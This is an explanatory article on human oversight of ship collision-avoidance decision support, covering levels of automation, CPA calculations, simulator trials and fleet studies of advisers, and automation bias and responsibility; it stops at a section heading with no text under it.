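# Human oversight of AI decision support in ships and other transport: who is responsible when the system advises and a person decides

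## What is the difference between a system that advises and one that decides?

A decision support system, or advisory system, informs, warns or recommends while a person chooses the action and carries it out. Ships, aircraft, trains and cars have such software. On a ship, it tracks other vessels by radar and radio, sounds an alarm when one will pass too close, and on some newer bridges proposes a change of course. A decision-maker, or autonomous function, determines the control action itself under specified conditions, whether or not a person is watching.

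People usually assign responsibility according to whether a system advises or decides. If the system only advised, the master, pilot, controller or driver made the decision and has to answer for it. This rule is simple to apply when the person does most of the work, but harder when the software does most of it and the person mainly agrees. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described the spread of jobs in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

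### The people on a ship's bridge

The bridge is the room from which the crew navigates. The master commands the ship, even while asleep in the cabin. For most of the day, an officer of the watch (OOW) is in charge of navigation as the master's representative, usually for a few hours at a time. A lookout watches and listens for other traffic, and a helmsman steers by hand when the autopilot is off. In harbours and narrow channels, a pilot, who specialises in the local waters, comes aboard to guide the ship.

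Parties who are not on the bridge also influence what happens there. The company that operates the ship writes its procedures, trains its crew and often chooses its equipment. A manufacturer builds the navigation software. The flag State, the country where the ship is registered, enforces the safety rules.

All of them work under the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. When two power-driven ships are crossing with a risk of collision, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way, and the other normally holds its course and speed. To judge the risk, officers rely on the closest point of approach (CPA), which is the distance at which the ships will pass if neither changes course or speed, and the time to closest point of approach (TCPA), which is the time left until they reach that point.

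### One encounter, five settings

Suppose a cargo ship is heading north at 15 knots in clear weather. A second ship, about seven nautical miles off its starboard bow, is heading west at the same speed. If neither alters course, they will pass 0.2 miles apart in about 20 minutes, which is far too close for large ships. The northbound ship has to give way. Its officer of the watch has a collision-avoidance program, which the company can set up in five ways.

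In the display setting, the screen shows the westbound ship's position, course and speed. The officer has to notice it, work out that the two ships will nearly meet, choose a manoeuvre and order it.

The warning setting also calculates CPA and TCPA, and raises an alarm when both fall below limits that someone set beforehand. The officer no longer relies on her own eye to notice the danger, but she still has to work out what to do about it.

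In the recommendation setting, the screen also shows a proposed turn of 30 degrees to starboard, which would take the ship behind the other vessel with more than a mile to spare, but the officer has to carry out the turn.

The veto setting shows the same proposal on the screen with a ten-second countdown. If the officer presses "cancel", the ship holds its course. If she does nothing, the program sends the new heading to the autopilot.

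In the automatic setting, the program turns the ship without a countdown when it calculates that a turn is needed. The officer finds out from the display or by feeling the deck tilt.

The last three settings can produce the same turn at almost the same moment, so the ship's track would not show which one was in use. They differ in what happens if the officer does nothing. With the display, the warning or the recommendation, she is in the loop, meaning that the ship does not turn until she acts. This does not guarantee safety, since the ship keeps heading towards the other one in the meantime. With the veto, she is on the loop, meaning that the system acts unless she intervenes. She is also on the loop with the automatic setting, as long as she is watching and can still take over in time. Otherwise, she is out of the loop.

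### Stages, levels and degrees

Engineers have a standard way to describe which work moves from the officer to the program as the settings change. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. They wanted an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far because, they argued, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

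In the encounter, the four stages are acquiring information from radar and radio reports, analysing it by calculating CPA and TCPA, selecting a turn of 30 degrees to starboard, and implementing that decision by moving the rudder. The display setting automates mostly acquisition, the warning setting adds analysis, and the recommendation setting adds much of the selection. The veto and automatic settings extend automation to all four stages.

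A designer can automate the stages in any order and each to a different extent. An ordinary autopilot automates implementation almost wholly, and holds a heading more steadily than most helmsmen, but the officer may have found the traffic, judged the risk and picked the heading herself. A bridge with an autopilot and no advisory system therefore has a lot of automation without automating any decisions about collisions. Calling one ship "more automated" than another leaves out which stages are automated, and that is what matters for responsibility.

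An older scale deals mainly with selecting and carrying out a decision. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, sets out ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The table paraphrases the version of the scale that Parasuraman and colleagues used, with the crossing ships as the example.

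| Level | Division of work | In the crossing encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help with the decision | The officer works out the turn herself |
| 2 | The computer offers all the alternatives | The screen lists every safe course and speed |
| 3 | The computer narrows them to a few | The screen lists two or three |
| 4 | The computer suggests one | The recommendation setting |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The ship turns when the officer presses "accept" |
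| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The veto setting |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person | The automatic setting, with a report on the screen |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only on request | The officer has to call up a log to learn why the ship turned |
| 9 | The computer acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person | Some turns appear on the screen and others do not |
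| 10 | The computer decides everything and ignores the person | The ship turns and the bridge controls have no effect |

Between levels 5 and 6, the officer goes from being in the loop to being on the loop. Most people would also draw the line between advising and deciding there, which is roughly right. However, the ten-level scale is less useful at its lower end. It puts the display and warning settings together at level 1 because neither offers the officer a manoeuvre, even though working on a ship with a collision alarm is very different from working on one without. The four stages capture that difference.

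Shipping has a classification of its own. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, needed rough categories when it reviewed how its treaties would apply to autonomous ships. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists four degrees of autonomy:

- Degree one is a ship with automated processes and decision support. Seafarers on board operate and control it. Some operations may run automatically and at times without supervision, but the seafarers are ready to take control.
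- Degree two is a ship under remote control from another location, with seafarers on board who can take over.
- Degree three is a ship under remote control with nobody on board.
- Degree four is a fully autonomous ship, whose operating system can make decisions and determine actions by itself.

These degrees classify whole ships, largely by where the people are, so they do little to distinguish systems that advise from systems that decide. The display, warning and recommendation settings all fall under degree one. The veto setting arguably does too, because degree one allows automated operations with a crew standing ready. On a generous reading, even the automatic setting could fall under degree one if the officer stays on the bridge.

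The loose wording has confused owners of ordinary ships, who have not known what to write when forms ask for a vessel's "degree of autonomy". In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, Crossley (2026) advised members of the insurer West P&I to answer "Not applicable" for conventionally operated ships with a full crew, since degree-one decision support is already standard across the world's fleet. His test was whether automation reduces, replaces or relocates human control. That is a better test than whether a ship has advanced equipment, though it doesn't specify how much reduction counts.

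The IMO has since moved towards looking at individual functions. Its new non-mandatory safety code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, defines a "control action" in terms that closely follow the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (IMO, *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, 2026). Kasimatis, writing for the classification society DNV in *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, expects autonomy to arrive "function by function and system by system".

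### Where advice shades into decision

The line between level 5 and level 6 is clearly defined, but in practice a system can make part of the decision at levels well below it, and a person can still have a real part in the decision at levels somewhat above it.

The display setting is the most modest of the five. In busy waters, hundreds of targets appear on the screen, and a program that showed them all would be close to useless. The software may therefore hide vessels that are moving slowly, those with a large CPA, or weak radar echoes that look like waves. Each filter reflects a judgement about what the officer needs to know. If the program has hidden a small fishing boat that lies behind the westbound ship, a turn to starboard looks safe, and the officer will freely make the wrong choice. Nobody recommended the turn, but whoever set the filter, perhaps a designer years earlier or a colleague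 on the previous watch, had removed the fact that would have changed her mind.

Alarm limits work in much the same way. If the CPA limit is half a mile, a ship that will pass at 0.4 miles sets off the alarm, but one that will pass at 0.6 miles does not. An officer who treats the alarm as the sign of danger has in effect let whoever entered the limit decide what counts as dangerous.

A list of options can also narrow the choice. An officer looking at three proposed turns may not think of slowing down. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 human factors design standard, identifies a problem that arises when the user can choose only among automated options that do not fit the situation.

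Time matters at least as much as information. In the veto setting, the officer has ten seconds to object. She can read the proposal in that time, but she probably cannot also look to starboard, compare the radar with what she sees, check the depth of water on the new heading and consider what the other ship is about to do. If she has only just looked up from the chart table, her silence is weak evidence that she agrees. The program has in effect made the decision, and she would need luck to catch a mistake.

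The same ten seconds can be enough in other circumstances. An officer who has followed the westbound ship for 15 minutes, and has already decided to turn 30 degrees to starboard, needs only a glance to confirm that the program is about to do what she intended. Whether the countdown is long enough therefore also depends on what the officer already knows when it starts.

A short countdown, or even none, can be reasonable when events move faster than people can. The FAA standard recommends that users have a means of overriding automation, except when there is not enough time for them to make a decision. That exception suits a car about to hit a pedestrian, but not the crossing ships, which had 20 minutes available. The ten-second limit came from how somebody set up the program, which could have displayed its proposal much earlier.

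A recommendation with no deadline can also come close to being a decision. Suppose the company tells its officers to follow the program unless they can give a written justification for not doing so. The software is still at level 4, but disagreeing with it now takes more work than agreeing, and that may be enough to make a tired officer on a night watch follow it. Whether a system advises or decides therefore depends partly on the software and partly on the instructions, workload and habits of the people using it.

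### Oversight and over-reliance

Human oversight is a person's ability to understand a system's outputs, check them, and intervene or override them in time. EDPS (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor on automated decision-making, similarly describes it as at least one human operator actively monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. Because the monitoring must be active, a master asleep in the cabin is not overseeing the system, despite having full authority over the ship.

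Oversight can fail even when the right person is present and has a working override button. One reason is automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than its possible failures warrant. An officer who used to look out of the window every few minutes but now waits for the alarm has become complacent. The term describes how she divides her attention and does not necessarily mean she is lazy.

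Automation bias means relying on a system's output in place of one's own search and judgement, and so repeating its errors. It leads to errors of omission and commission. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning of it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on patient safety, gives the example of an excessive dose that nobody responds to because no warning appears. On the bridge, an officer makes the same kind of error when she never looks for the fishing boat that the program failed to track. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, the program has a false position for the westbound ship and proposes a turn towards it, and the officer makes the turn although looking out of the window would have shown her the mistake.

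Complacency and automation bias overlap, and Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, trace both to similar processes of attention. Neither term fits every case in which a person follows bad advice. An officer may check the recommendation carefully against everything available to her, find nothing wrong and still hit something. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following the system where it is reliable and departing from it where it is not. Distrusting the system across the board does not achieve this, because ignoring a valid alarm is no safer than obeying a false one. Calibrated reliance is hard because the officer may have no way of knowing whether the system is reliable in the situation she faces.

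### What it means to be responsible

The word "responsible" covers several things that often, but not always, occur together. Suppose the officer accepts the program's recommendation, turns to starboard and strikes the fishing boat.

Operational responsibility is the duty to run the vehicle safely at a given moment. During the watch, the officer had that duty for the navigation, under the master's command. She would have had it even if there had been no collision. The responsible person does not always have to be present. Kasimatis explains that the MASS Code keeps a master responsible for the ship, and able to intervene, even when the master is not on board.

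Liability is the legal obligation to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. It arises after the harm, and it can fall on someone who took no part in the navigation. A shipping company may have to pay for the fishing boat even if nobody in its offices knew about the encounter at the time.

Moral blame depends more than legal liability does on what a person knew and could have done. The officer seems blameworthy if she had ten quiet minutes and never looked up from the screen. She seems much less blameworthy if the company had given her two jobs at once and trained her to trust the program. A court might reach the same verdict on liability in both cases.

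The duty to explain is the obligation to account for the accident to investigators, the injured and other seafarers who could make the same mistake. The officer has the strongest duty to explain, and she can describe what she saw and why she accepted the turn, but she probably cannot explain why the program lost track of the fishing boat. To find that out, an investigator needs the manufacturer's help and a record of the software version, settings and sensor data at the time.

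The IMO found the same problem in its treaty review. It listed the master's role and responsibility and liability as separate issues, and noted that legal terms such as "fault", "negligence" and "intention" would need thought where autonomous technology causes the harm. Courts developed those terms to judge the conduct of people and companies, but a program has no intentions when it proposes a bad turn.

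The FAA standard prohibits designers from removing the user from command, because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and because automation can fail. The first reason implies that users must be able to determine the outcome, since they will have to answer for it. If filters, countdowns and company instructions have taken away most of that ability, the same reasoning gives grounds to doubt that the user alone should answer for the outcome.

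## How does a collision-avoidance adviser work, and does it help?

A collision-avoidance adviser detects nearby vessels, estimates where each one is going, calculates how close it will pass, classifies the encounter under the COLREGs, and searches for a course or speed that keeps the ship clear. An error at any step carries over into the next. The officer sees the recommendation as a line on a chart, which looks the same whether the readings behind it were good or bad.

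One such product is Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), from the Finnish company Wärtsilä. In *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*, Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022) tested it with navigators in bridge simulators at Chalmers University of Technology, as a project for the Swedish maritime research body Lighthouse. Wärtsilä did not disclose the algorithms in detail, so the researchers had to describe AIM by its inputs, settings and advice.

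### From sensors to tracks

A ship has three main electronic ways to find other vessels. Radar sends out radio pulses and measures the direction and distance of whatever reflects them. Cameras with image-recognition software pick out vessels by their appearance. The automatic identification system (AIS) broadcasts each ship's name, position, course and speed by radio. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) also lists laser scanners and sound sensors for more autonomous ships.

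Each of these misses different things. Rain and waves also reflect radar, and a small fibreglass boat may return an echo no stronger than a wave's. Fog, darkness and glare spoil camera images. AIS shows only vessels with a working transmitter, and the accuracy of its reports depends on the other ship's equipment and crew. If a trawler's crew forget to change their status to "fishing", an adviser that relies on AIS may treat the trawler as an ordinary ship. If interference shifts a ship's satellite position, its AIS report gives the wrong position.

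The software then combines the readings, a step known as sensor fusion. It must match the radar echo, camera image and AIS report that belong to the same vessel. It can merge a tug and the barge behind it into one target if it allows too much distance between matched readings, or show one ship as two if it allows too little. When radar and AIS put the same ship in different places, the software also needs a rule for choosing between them, which the officer may not know.

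Tracking software joins the successive positions of each target and estimates its course and speed from them. Single readings jump about, so the software smooths them over time. This steadies the track, but a target's turn then shows up late. Two vessels that pass close together can swap tracks, which leaves the software with the wrong course for both.

Simulator trials often leave these problems out. At Chalmers, AIM received AIS reports but no radar data, for technical reasons. The researchers considered this acceptable because the simulated sea had no wind or current, though they noted that this setup did not comply with the COLREGs. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), a study of how to explain such advice to navigators, assumed that the system had the exact position of every other ship. Trials like these can test the choice of manoeuvre, but they provide little evidence of how an adviser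 performs when it has failed to detect something.

### How close will the ships pass?

Once the program has a track, it can calculate the CPA and TCPA. Let **r** be the target's position relative to the officer's own ship, and **v** its velocity relative to that ship. If neither ship changes course or speed, the target's relative position after a time t will be **r** + **v**t. The distance between the ships is smallest when the derivative of its square, 2(**r**·**v**) + 2t|**v**|², equals zero. Solving for t gives the two formulas:

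TCPA = −(**r**·**v**) / |**v**|²

CPA = |**r** + **v**·TCPA|

A negative TCPA means the ships have already passed their closest point. If both ships have the same course and speed, |**v**| is zero, the distance between them never changes, and the TCPA is undefined.

Suppose the officer's ship is heading north at 12 knots, and a target 4 nautical miles east and 4 miles north of it is heading west at 12 knots. With the east component written first, **r** is (4, 4). The relative velocity **v** is (−12, 0) minus (0, 12), which is (−12, −12). Then **r**·**v** is −96 and |**v**|² is 288, so the TCPA is 96/288 of an hour, or 20 minutes. The target's relative position will then be (4 − 4, 4 − 4), so the CPA is zero and the ships will collide.

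The table shows how errors in the target data affect the calculation. The alarm goes off if the CPA is below 0.5 miles and the TCPA is below 24 minutes, the settings Weber and colleagues chose for AIM.

| Data on the target | TCPA | CPA | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.0 minutes | 0 miles | Yes |
| Course wrong by 5 degrees (275 instead of 270) | 20.9 minutes | 0.25 miles | Yes |
| Speed too low by 2 knots | 21.6 minutes | 0.51 miles | No |
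| Position 1 mile too far north | 22.5 minutes | 0.71 miles | No |

The last two errors both silence the alarm at this point. With the wrong speed, the calculated CPA shrinks as the ships approach, and the alarm sounds about half a minute late, but with a constant position error, the calculated CPA stays at 0.71 miles until the ships collide, and the alarm never sounds. An officer taking compass bearings of the real ship would find it at 45 degrees every time, and a steady bearing on an approaching ship is the traditional sign of a collision course. She can catch the mistake this way only if she checks a ship the program hasn't warned her about.

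The limits are also a matter of judgement. To set the CPA limit, Weber and colleagues drew on an analysis of 600,000 encounters at 36 locations. Near the Danish island of Anholt, ships kept about a mile clear ahead and astern but only 0.4 miles to each side, while in the narrow Sound between Denmark and Sweden the distance was about 0.3 miles all round. They chose 0.5 miles for all locations. They set the TCPA limit at 24 minutes largely so that AIM would show its advice at the start of a 20- to 25-minute exercise. A later analysis of Norwegian traffic found that ships acted on average 18 to 20 minutes before the closest point and passed about 0.6 miles apart. This supports the settings as averages, but encounters varied widely.

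### Choosing and showing a manoeuvre

Once the program has predicted that two ships will meet, it has to classify the encounter under the COLREGs to determine which of them should move. It does this mainly from the angles between the ships. Ships that meet head-on both turn to starboard. A ship that comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind another's beam (the line straight out from its side) is overtaking and has to keep clear. The target in the example lies 45 degrees to starboard, so the encounter is a crossing and the northbound ship has to give way.

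Near the boundary between two categories, a small error can reverse which ship must give way. A ship approaching from 112 degrees to the right of another's bow is crossing, and the other ship must give way. At 113 degrees, the approaching ship is overtaking and must keep clear.

Programmers can write these tests as explicit geometry or have a program learn them from examples. *Navigation-GPT* (2025) trained a language model on examples that included 5,000 encounters labelled by type and 150,000 three-ship scenarios in which experienced captains had refined and checked the avoiding action. A model trained this way might pick up habits that nobody has written down as rules. The test was limited, though, because the researchers analysed the model's decisions in four encounter scenarios and assumed that the two ships handled identically.

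The next step is to find a manoeuvre that works. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), which presents a simulator for developing navigation software, describes a simple method in which a learned program proposes a short series of actions and a checking program adds 14 alternatives: four ways of slowing down, six gradual turns of 8, 16 or 24 degrees to either side, and four routes towards the destination. The checking program projects all nearby vessels forward for 160 seconds at constant velocity, simulates each candidate, and rules out those in which two hulls overlap. In the crossing example the ships approach each other at 17 knots, so they close only about three-quarters of a mile in that time. This makes the method better suited to a last-minute check than to planning a turn 20 minutes ahead.

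AIM looks much further ahead, but it also assumes that the other ships will keep their course and speed. In the example, an immediate turn of 30 degrees to starboard would increase the CPA from zero to 1.46 miles. If the westbound ship turned 30 degrees to port at the same moment, the ships would collide in less than 15 minutes. The COLREGs discourage that turn to port, but an officer avoiding a third vessel might make it anyway. AIM updates its advice continuously and could respond once the track showed the turn, though by then the ships would be closer together.

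The longer a ship waits, the more it has to turn, even when the other ship does nothing unexpected. If the northbound ship makes the same 30-degree turn ten minutes later, it opens up only 0.73 miles, and it would need to turn about 60 degrees to get back to 1.4. This is why the TCPA setting affects the advice as well as the alarm. Weber and colleagues explain that a high setting produces an early suggestion with a small change of course, and a low one produces a later suggestion with a larger change. If AIM cannot find any manoeuvre that meets the CPA setting, it lowers the setting and notifies the officer. An officer who overlooks the notice could accept a turn believing it leaves half a mile when it leaves less.

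AIM draws its preferred manoeuvre as a blue line on an electronic chart and offers alternatives through on-screen tiles. A "play ahead" function shows where the ships would end up if the officer followed the suggestion and the other ships held their course and speed. AIM sometimes listed a full 360-degree turn without labelling it as an emergency manoeuvre, and some navigators took it for an equally valid option.

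The officer can also accept a suggestion on the screen. If the autopilot is following a planned track, the ship then changes course automatically, which corresponds to level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The officer normally still has to make any change of speed.

### Why the collision rules resist coding

The COLREGs assign many duties by geometry, which seems to suit a computer, but they also rely on judgement. Rule 8 requires an avoiding action to be positive, made "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship". Rule 2 requires any precaution called for by the "ordinary practice of seamen" or by the special circumstances of the case.

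CPA and TCPA settings can roughly represent "positive" and "ample time". No comparable setting exists for the ordinary practice of seamen, which depends on the waters, the traffic, the ship, and what other seafarers are likely to do. The Chalmers navigators all claimed to know what good seamanship was, but defined it differently. A common element was awareness of how one's own manoeuvre would affect other vessels in the area, which AIM does not assess. The navigators all agreed that AIM did not have seamanship and that no algorithm could.

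Traffic with more than two ships is harder still, because the steering rules mostly describe encounters between two ships. A ship may have to hold its course for one vessel while giving way to another. In that case, AIM ignores the duty to hold course and gives way. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) examines a deliberately simplified avoidance program that handles threats one at a time, in order of priority, and cannot consider them all together. The researchers' method automatically searches for traffic patterns in which this limitation leads to a collision.

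AIM's advice to two ships can conflict when a third is involved, as in an encounter that Weber and colleagues placed off Halland, on the Swedish coast. Alpha was overtaking Charlie, 2.9 miles away, and meeting Bravo head-on, 12.3 miles away. There was land to starboard of Alpha and Charlie. AIM advised Alpha to turn to port to pass Charlie, and advised Bravo to turn to starboard for the head-on meeting. Because Alpha and Bravo were facing each other, both turns would have taken them towards the same side. If both officers had followed the advice, they might have turned the head-on meeting into a crossing, with consequences that neither program had accounted for.

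It is hard to say whether the advice to Alpha was wrong. Ships that meet head-on should turn to starboard, so the turn to port may have broken the rule, but Bravo was 12 miles away, so the rule arguably did not yet apply. Turning away from the land could also count as good seamanship. Alpha could have slowed down and stayed behind Charlie, but AIM did not suggest this. Judging by the recorded tracks, most of the navigators on Alpha instead appear to have assumed that Bravo would see how little room Alpha had and turn far enough to starboard for Alpha to overtake Charlie on Charlie's port side. The researchers note that this may violate the COLREGs, and ask whether anyone should program it. There were too few runs to establish how common the behaviour is, but a program that followed the rules strictly would still encounter navigators who behave this way.

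People do not always apply the geometry correctly either. In the Anholt encounter, the angles made Bravo a crossing ship that had to give way to Alpha, but some navigators on both ships thought that Alpha was overtaking. Under the rules, an officer who is unsure whether she is overtaking must assume that she is, so the mistake was a cautious one on Alpha. It was dangerous on Bravo, because a navigator who made it would expect Alpha to keep clear. If Alpha's officer had trusted AIM's classification and Bravo's officer had trusted her own judgement, each could have waited for the other to give way.

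### What the Chalmers navigators did with the advice

The Chalmers researchers ran their trial in late 2020 with 19 Swedish navigators, all men. Seven were final-year students, and only three were working as officers of the watch or senior officers at the time. The rest included instructors and two pilots. They sailed in groups of three, each on his own simulated bridge, through three encounters of about 25 minutes in calm, clear weather. They had AIM in some encounters but not others, and nobody sailed the same encounter both with and without it. This produced 33 individual runs with AIM and 30 without.

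Before each run, the navigators had ten minutes to write down which ship they would manoeuvre to avoid, what they would do and when, and how they expected the other ships to behave. In 44 of 56 comparisons (79%), the navigator and AIM identified the same ship as the main one to avoid. In 40 of 55 (73%), the navigator planned the same type of manoeuvre that AIM first suggested. Only 17 of those 40 plans were virtually identical to AIM's suggestion. In the other 23, the navigator intended to act later and more sharply.

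This agreement is difficult to interpret because the report is unclear about when the navigators could see AIM's advice. According to one part, the instructor switched AIM on after they had written their plans, but another part lists AIM among the sources they could consult while planning. If some of them saw the advice first, the figures would overstate how far they and the program reached the same answer independently.

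The researchers also assessed whether AIM had changed what navigators did in 29 runs. They judged its influence "likely" in 11, because the navigator departed from his plan and did what AIM suggested. They found no influence in 16 and could not decide in two. So advice that navigators were free to ignore may have altered the manoeuvre in more than a third of these runs. However, navigators also change their plans when other ships surprise them. Across all runs, with and without AIM, 18 of 58 plans needed some adaptation and another seven were replaced by a different manoeuvre. The report does not give separate figures for the two conditions, so it is unclear in how many of the 11 runs the navigator would have changed his plan anyway.

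The trial also does not establish that the changes were improvements. It compared plans, tracks and opinions, but not the passing distances achieved with and without AIM.

It did show that navigators could use help predicting what other ships will do. They were wrong in 42 of 109 predictions, even though each encounter involved only three ships. None of these mistakes led to an unsafe situation, because the navigators adapted. But they could not have used AIM's forecast to see which ship was about to turn, because it assumes that every other ship carries on as before.

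Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) analysed the interviews in more detail in *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*. Many navigators treated AIM as a second opinion, and called it a "buddy", a "co-pilot" or a "thought checker". They liked being able to see how a manoeuvre would play out and praised the program for being easy to use, but found it blunt because it considered the situation only from their own ship.

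The navigators' trust in AIM depended partly on timing. They tended to dismiss it if its suggestions conflicted with their own judgment early in an encounter, and some called it potentially dangerous. They seemed more tolerant of odd suggestions later if the first ones had matched their judgment. This is a poor basis for deciding how much to rely on AIM, because a correct answer to an easy problem at the start is weak evidence that it will solve the harder problem that follows. The navigators were aware in general terms of the danger of relying on it too much, and worried that less skilled officers would stop thinking for themselves. Several preferred to use AIM in quiet traffic and to rely on the radar and the view from the window when it was busy.

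*Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support* (Aylward, 2022) combines this trial with two other projects, covering 65 bridge officers and 16 shore-based traffic operators in all. Aylward found that the participants expected decision support to change their work, but not necessarily in the ways its designers intended.

### Attitudes and decisions in newer studies

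In a more recent survey from Antwerp, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) showed professional and student seafarers still images of two encounters, one simple and one crowded. Respondents first said what they would do, then saw the same situation with output that the researchers had prepared by hand for a "maritime assistant". The survey ran between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened it, 66 completed it, about half of them captains or officers of the watch.

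The respondents were cautiously favourable. They tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or suspicious, but were neutral on statements of trust in it. Their trust did not differ significantly between the simple and the crowded encounter. They generally said the advice had not changed what they intended to do. Some feared that officers would stop thinking for themselves, that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic, or that the assistant would give bad advice after a sensor failure or interference with satellite positioning.

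The assistant's advice was always correct, and most respondents had already reached the expected answer, so they had little reason to change their minds. The survey therefore does not show that seafarers resist bad advice, and it measures attitudes rather than over-reliance. The 100 people who dropped out may also have had different views from those who finished.

Simulator trials can record what people do, but several recent ones deal with related questions:

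- *A Remote Operator's Ship Collision Avoidance Performance Evaluation Model* (2025) compares the decisions of remote operators in training with those of an AI system. This sets the person against the program, and does not show how well they do together.
- Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*, studied trust in a ship that navigates itself under supervision, which is a different job from choosing whether to take advice.
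- *Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems* used eye-tracking, simulator data and interviews to study seven experienced navigators, but they were reacting to another vessel's unusual behaviour.
- *Digital technologies can modify the decision making process on ship bridges* is closer to the Chalmers trial. It put a route-planning adviser into a bridge simulator, in a familiar coastal setting.

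To measure whether an adviser helps, a trial has to compare how safely similar encounters end with and without it. To measure over-reliance, it also has to include some wrong advice and count how often people follow it. Researchers in aviation and other fields have run experiments with deliberately wrong advice for decades, but neither the Chalmers trial nor the Antwerp survey did so.

### Results from working fleets

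Companies that sell these systems make stronger claims. Maritime Professional's *Tech Talk* reports one company's claim that it had validated more than 250 collision scenarios in busy, narrow waters such as the Kiel Fjord, and that detection, analysis and the other functions had all "performed excellently". The company was judging its own system, and its description includes no failure rate that a buyer could compare with that of another product or an unaided officer.

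Orca AI, which sells a navigation platform, and NorthStandard, a mutual insurer of shipowners, studied 139 ships over 10.8 million nautical miles, according to Ship Management International's *Joint Orca AI-NorthStandard study highlights strong impact of AI on navigational safety*. High-severity close encounters fell by 52% over 12 months. The study defined these by the closest point of approach, the time to reach it, the COLREGs situation and traffic density. The announcement describes the fleet as ships of mixed types, but the trade publication Riviera describes all 139 as container ships. The difference matters to an owner judging whether the result applies to a tanker or a ferry.

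The 52% improvement is the difference between the first three months after installation and months 10 to 12. Crews had Orca AI's platform in both periods, so the figure does not show how ships with the system compare with ships without it. It would understate the benefit if the platform had already made the ships safer in the first few weeks. But if crews had struggled with an unfamiliar screen at first, part of the improvement would only be recovery from that.

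Other things may have changed during the year, such as routes, season and crews. According to the study, ships also followed their companies' safety procedures more closely in open water. If managers ashore had begun to follow up close encounters, officers might have kept further away from other ships without taking advice from the screen. The announcement mentions no comparison fleet that would help rule this out.

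The regional figures are another reason for caution about the headline figure of 52%. Close encounters fell by 36% in the North and Baltic Seas and by 18% in the seas around China and Japan. If the study calculated all its figures in the same way, the drop elsewhere must have been greater than 52%. The benefit would then have been smaller in these congested waters, where Orca AI says crews relied on the platform more heavily.

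Close encounters are still a sensible measure, because collisions are too rare for 139 ships to show a reliable change in a year. A stronger study would also follow similar ships without the system over the same months, or use old AIS records to check how often the same ships had close encounters before installation.

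## Why do capable people stop checking a system that is usually right?

When a system is nearly always right, nearly every check on it proves unnecessary. People with other work to do check it less and less, so they may not be looking on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1990s, mostly with simulated aircraft. Unlike the ship trials, their studies deliberately gave people an aid that made mistakes.

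### An aid that failed 12 times in 100

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, compared people doing the same job with and without an automated decision aid. She described the experiment in a report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, and published it with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Their main task was to keep a drifting circle on target with a joystick. They also had to press one button when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map and another when any of four gauges entered its red zone. For half of the students, an on-screen aid announced these events and showed which button to press. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges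 and map were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the six unannounced events | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, and the students without it missed 3%. (Skitka's discussion section gives the aided group's success rate on these events as 65%, but the rate calculated from her results is 59%.) The aided students also followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

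Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the gap between the two groups as a warning about modern cockpits. But the aided students did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the other group on the 88 events the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the other 12. The aid would have done more harm than good if a mistake on one of the 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much damage as a mistake on one of the 88.

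The students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure for both was 94%. They relied on it too much even though they underrated it, which suggests that telling people a system is fallible will not be enough to make them check it.

The students' sense of responsibility was more closely related to their mistakes. Those who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match) and of commission (0.66). Those who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. However, Skitka asked these questions after the flights, and students who checked more would also have noticed more of the aid's mistakes, so their doubt may have resulted from careful checking rather than caused it.

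### Professional pilots and two-person crews

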